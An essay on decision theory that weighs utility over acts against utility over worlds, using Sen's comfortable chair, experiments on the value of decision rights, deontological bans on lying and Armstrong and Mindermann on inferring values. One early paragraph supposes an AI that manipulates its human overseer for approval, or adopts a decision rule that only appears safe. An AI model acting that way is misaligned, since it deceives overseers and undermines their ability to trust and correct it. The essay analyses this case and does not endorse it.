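*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes four steps that connect an agent with its environment. The environment determines what the agent observes, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. Utility may also depend on time. For example, an agent called Twitch-bot gets a utility of 1 for twitching at the first moment and 0 for everything else, so it doesn't need beliefs.

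Suppose another machine gets a utility of 1 for every twitch, now or later. It still values only its own acts, but it needs beliefs about the world, because it can't twitch with a flat battery. If stopping for a minute to recharge would let it twitch for another year, it should stop. Similarly, a person who wants to go her whole life without lying has to predict which jobs would put pressure on her to lie. Beliefs about consequences are useless only to an agent that cares about nothing beyond its present act.

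The essay's other examples of agents with utility over actions include "ditto bot", which wants to do whatever it did before, and deontologists, people who judge acts by moral rules. The second example is too simple, because a deontologist usually needs to know a good deal about the world to tell which acts her rules forbid. A rule against killing forbids acts because of their effect, and a rule about keeping promises requires her to remember what she promised.

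The essay also describes agents that value the rule they use to make decisions. If a machine picks each act for the approval it will get from a human overseer, it has a reason to persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. A machine that instead adopts whichever decision rule the overseer would approve of most has no direct reason to do this, because the overseer would disapprove of a rule that openly involves manipulation. But it might still adopt a rule that only appears safe.

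### The comfortable chair

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that result was chosen. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair. But if the guests choose their own seats, this guest won't rush to take it and settles for a plainer one.

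If the outcomes are only chairs, the guest seems to prefer the comfortable chair when led to it, but the plain chair when getting the comfortable one would mean grabbing it. If the outcomes include how the guest came to sit there, the preferences are consistent. For example, being led to the comfortable chair might have a utility of 10, taking a plain chair 5, and grabbing the comfortable chair 2.

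The other available options can matter too. The guest who turned down the only comfortable chair in the garden might happily take one of two equally comfortable chairs, because another guest could still have the other. These choices look inconsistent unless we distinguish taking the only comfortable chair from taking one of two.

Sen also argues that the act of choosing matters because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A doctor who can't decide which of two treatments is better still has to give one of them. She can pick one that she doesn't judge to be worse than the other, without judging it to be at least as good. An observer who took her choice as proof of a preference would be wrong. Sen thinks that a theory of maximizing behaviour can accommodate both concerns if we formulate it properly.

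### The price of deciding for oneself

People's desire to decide for themselves is hard to measure because deciding usually brings other benefits. A manager may keep a decision because she knows more than her staff, or because she expects them to choose what suits themselves rather than her. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate the value of deciding itself from these other reasons.

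One person, the principal, can run a project herself or leave it to another, the agent. Whoever runs it chooses between two versions and decides how much effort to pay for. Each unit of effort raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The principal also states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him run the project. He runs it only if the effort he has chosen is at least that high.

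In one of the ten games, the principal earns 180 points if she runs the project and it succeeds, 140 if the agent runs his favourite version and it succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of e costs 0.01e² points. If the principal keeps the decision, her best effort is 40, which costs 16. She gets 164 with probability 0.4 and 84 with probability 0.6, an average of 116. If the agent decides and chooses an effort of 40, she gets 140 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, which also averages 116. A principal who wanted only the highest average earnings would therefore demand an effort of 40 from the agent. One who demanded 90 would be requiring an average of 136, about 17 per cent more.

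The second half of the experiment controls for other reasons the principal might have for demanding more, such as a dislike of risk or an opinion about how much the agent should earn. She now faces two lotteries over payments to herself and another person. One has the same payments and probabilities as keeping the decision would have had, and the other has the same as handing it over at her minimum. She isn't told where the lotteries come from, and she states the smallest sure payment she would take in place of each. If she cares only about payments, the two amounts should be equal, because she chose the minimum that made her indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. If she values the second lottery more, the difference is the compensation she wanted for giving up the decision.

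Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals. They found an average premium of 17.0 per cent, against 16.7 per cent in the original. They also had 30 pairs make the principal's choices together and found a premium of 17.6 per cent. The premium was 8.6 per cent in the 21 pairs where both members were satisfied with how they had reached their decisions, and 38.7 per cent in the nine pairs where someone had felt excluded or given up. Nine pairs is a small sample, and the researchers call this comparison exploratory in their 2023 journal article.

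The premium could come from a dislike of being subject to someone else's decision, a liking for power over others, or a wish to carry out one's own decisions. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by changing the agent. Some of their 274 principals in France and Japan dealt with a person, some with a computer program, and some with a program that decided on behalf of a person who did nothing. The premium was between 13 and 25 per cent in every version. Principals wanted about as much for giving up a decision to a program that affected nobody else as for giving it up to a person, so the wish to carry out one's own decisions seems to explain the premium.

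The experiment is abstract, as Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge, and choosing a minimum effort differs from pricing a lottery. Mistakes could explain some of the gap, but random mistakes should push premiums both up and down, and 89 per cent of the principals had a positive average premium. The researchers also report that the result held up in their checks for several other explanations, including people's tendency to rank options differently when they price them than when they choose between them.

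A utility function that depends only on what each person earns can't explain the premium, because the earnings and their probabilities are the same in both halves of the experiment. Utility over worlds can explain it, because two worlds with the same earnings can still differ in who made the decision.

### Including acts in worlds

A defender of utility over worlds can treat lying in the same way. Since worlds include what the agent does, the utility function can give lower numbers to those in which the agent lies. If the rest of a world's value is C(w) and the agent adds or subtracts a fixed amount g(a) for the act itself, then

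V(a) = g(a) + Σ P(w | a) · C(w).

Suppose a patient will certainly take a drug if the doctor says it has no side effects, but will take it with probability one half if the doctor tells the truth. Apart from any objection to lying, the outcome is worth 88 if the patient takes the drug and 80 otherwise, so lying is worth 88 and telling the truth is worth 0.5 × 88 + 0.5 × 80 = 84. A doctor who subtracts 5 for lying values the lie at 83, so she tells the truth. But she would lie if the benefit of lying over telling the truth were more than 5. A finite penalty can be outweighed by a large enough benefit, so it doesn't describe someone who would refuse to lie whatever the consequences.

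One way to represent that person is to rank options first by how likely they are to involve a lie, and to use consequences only to break ties. This ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. It puts telling the truth to a patient who recovers first, telling the truth to one who stays ill second, and lying to one who recovers third. Continuity requires some lottery between the first and third options to be as good as the second. But a lottery with any chance of a lie is worse than the second option, and one with no chance of a lie is better. Expected utility therefore can't represent this person's preferences if each world is assigned a single utility number.

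Risk is also a problem for the prohibition itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an absolute ban on killing an innocent person. Almost any act has some small chance of killing someone. If avoiding that chance always takes priority, a doctor should leave a hundred patients in pain rather than raise it by one in a billion. We could instead forbid only acts with more than, say, a 5 per cent chance of killing someone. But then two acts with a 3 per cent chance each would be allowed separately, although together they have a chance of about 5.9 per cent. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006. A ban on lying is easier to apply, since people usually know whether they are about to lie. The encyclopedia suggests that moral theories may need to explain how to rank risky acts, whether or not anyone translates the theories into utilities.

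In Savage's theory, including acts in outcomes also means that the agent has to rank more impossible acts. One such act leads to "the patient recovers after my lie" in some states and to "the patient recovers after I told the truth" in others. Jeffrey's theory again avoids the problem.

### One lie to prevent five

Many people who object to lying would refuse to tell one lie even to prevent five others. This is hard to explain if lies are just bad things that the world should contain fewer of. The philosophers James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, among others, have argued that utilities can still represent such duties, as long as different agents can rank worlds differently. An agent can then count her own lies differently from other people's.

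We can compare three utility functions that are otherwise indifferent to what happens.

| The agent subtracts 1 for | One lie now to prevent five lies by others | One lie now to prevent five of her own later |
|---|---|---|
| every lie anyone tells | lie | lie |
| every lie she tells | refuse | lie |
| a lie she tells now | refuse | refuse |

Someone who refuses in both cases needs the last of these functions, or something like it. But "now" refers to a different time each day, so her utilities change. On Monday, she would accept a well-paid job that requires her to lie on Friday, because her utility function on Monday gives no weight to Friday's lies. On Friday, she would refuse to tell them. The translation fits each choice she makes, but it represents a person with one lifelong principle as a series of agents whose preferences conflict.

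In 2011, the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that some moral theories can't be turned into consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. On his account, consequentialism requires a single ranking shared by everyone. The last two functions in the table don't meet this requirement. That matters for ethics but not for decision theory, which doesn't require two people to share a utility function.

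Brown also pointed out that consequentialism leaves no room for moral dilemmas, and this limit does affect decision theory. Suppose a doctor has promised the same dose to two patients and believes that giving it to either one would be wrong. Any ranking of her options puts at least one at the top, so if top-ranked acts are permissible, no ranking can represent her belief that both acts are wrong. We could still use utilities to predict which patient will get the dose.

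Acts that go beyond duty raise a similar problem. Giving a kidney to a stranger may be the best thing someone could do, yet most people think it is permissible to keep it. A single ranking can place giving above keeping, but it can't also show that keeping is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Portmore and Seth Lazar propose solving this by separating an act's moral ranking from how much the person who does it sacrifices.

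### A utility function for any behaviour

Utilities can represent not only these attitudes to acts but, as Demski concedes, any behaviour whatever. Take any policy π, and let a history h be everything the agent observes and does over its life. Then define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π chooses, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no agent can get more. So every agent with a fixed policy maximizes the expected value of some utility function, including one that moves at random-looking intervals or buys back at a loss what it has just sold. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses almost the same construction to show that an agent that values its decision rule can behave exactly like one that values individual acts, differing only in its internal workings.

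The essay also applies utilities to weakness of will. It describes someone who wants to quit smoking but lights a cigarette on a bad day as having a utility function that depends on her state of mind. She values her health in some states and the act of smoking in others. This description fits what she does, but it leaves out that she thinks she has failed.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem places no limit on what the outcomes can be. They can be states of the world, such as how many paperclips there are, or whole histories. If they are histories, even twitch-bot satisfies the theorem's conditions, though it has no goals in the world. This is a problem for a common argument that any very capable agent must have such goals. According to that argument, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be led to lose money for nothing, so a capable agent will learn to maximize it.

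The choice between states and histories also affects the argument for transitivity in which someone pays to end up with the goods they started with. If they care only about the final state, they have lost money for nothing. But if they care about the history, they may have enjoyed the trading, just as a walker can enjoy a path that ends where it began. So we can say they wasted money only if we already know that they don't care about the trades.

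Limiting utility to states does little to rule out caring about the act itself if the states are very detailed. Every act leaves traces, even if only in the positions of air molecules, and a utility function could reward exactly those traces. To exclude this, we have to describe states coarsely, by features such as health or the number of paperclips. Deciding which features to include requires an opinion about what agents of this kind might want, which the theorem doesn't provide.

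Someone might object that the doctor doesn't really have the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever she does. If we asked whether she would rather have her patient recover or carry on with her usual behaviour while the patient dies, she would choose the recovery. Her answer is good evidence, but answering is also an action, so the construction can assign 1 to it too. Her answer counts against that utility function only if we take it as a report of what she wants.

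### Why simplicity is not enough

We have to know what the agent does before we can write this utility function down, so it can't predict anything. Demski's preference for simple beliefs and utilities also seems to exclude it, since the function has to list everything the agent does.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that preferring simpler explanations of an agent's behaviour does not identify the sensible one. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner can include mistakes and biases, because real people don't maximize perfectly. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour.

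Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the doctor does works by calculating probabilities of infection and comparing expected utilities. Call this program D. We can now describe her in at least three other ways:

- She is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever D outputs.
- She is perfectly irrational, always picks the worst action by her own standards, and hates doing whatever D outputs.
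- She wants nothing, and her planner simply runs D.

Each description adds only a few lines to D. No description that reproduces her behaviour can be much shorter than D, because otherwise we could use it to write a program for that behaviour shorter than D. So all three are almost as simple as any description can be. A description that correctly separates her values from her biases may well be longer, since it must also specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, which isn't needed to reproduce that behaviour.

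This doesn't refute Demski's point about prediction. All these descriptions contain D, so they all predict that the doctor will withhold the drug from a patient with heatstroke. Simplicity can therefore help us predict what she will do while leaving open what she wants. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because on the description that makes her perfectly irrational, helping her would mean stopping her from curing people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their values.

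### Restricting what utility may depend on

Broome assumes that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Grabbing the comfortable chair and being led to it differ in whether the guest has been greedy, which is a reasonable thing to care about, so they count as two outcomes. If nothing makes it reasonable to prefer twitching to keeping still, they count as one outcome when everything else is equal, which rules out the utility function that gives 1 to a twitch and 0 to stillness.

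This gives the theory content again, but rationality now requires more than consistency. Someone who thinks that reason doesn't constrain basic wants will reject Broome's rule, and those who accept it can disagree about particular cases. For example, whether they use it to defend or condemn the Allais choices depends on whether they think it reasonable to feel worse about winning nothing after turning down a sure prize.

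The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a way to state such restrictions explicitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they describe each option by the properties the agent notices in it. Some belong to the option itself, like the chair's comfort. Others concern the option in its context, like being the best chair left, or the context alone, like being a guest in someone's garden. A theorist can then specify which properties may count. A more relaxed response, which the encyclopedia associates with the philosopher Francesco Guala, is to accept that any preferences can fit the theory and use it only to organize what we know about someone's beliefs and desires.

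Even a simple restriction can make a claim about utility testable. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on its present act, is the same at all times, and never gives two acts the same value. The agent must then do the same thing whenever it has the same options, so we can reject the claim the first time it does something else. We must rule out ties because an agent that is indifferent to everything could do anything. Allowing utility to depend on the agent's internal state weakens the test, since the agent may then act differently whenever that state changes. State-dependent utility similarly allows the value of an outcome to change with the circumstances.

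The experiments on decision rights are an example of a successful restriction. If utility depended only on earnings, the premium should have been zero, but it wasn't. Adding one term for making the decision oneself could have been just an excuse for the failed prediction, but the premium reappeared in Cologne, France and Japan. People with a high premium in one game also tended to have a high one in the others, though Ferreira and colleagues found that this consistency was only moderate. We can test a doctor's objection to lying in the same way, by checking whether the penalty that explains her honesty with one patient also predicts what she tells the next.
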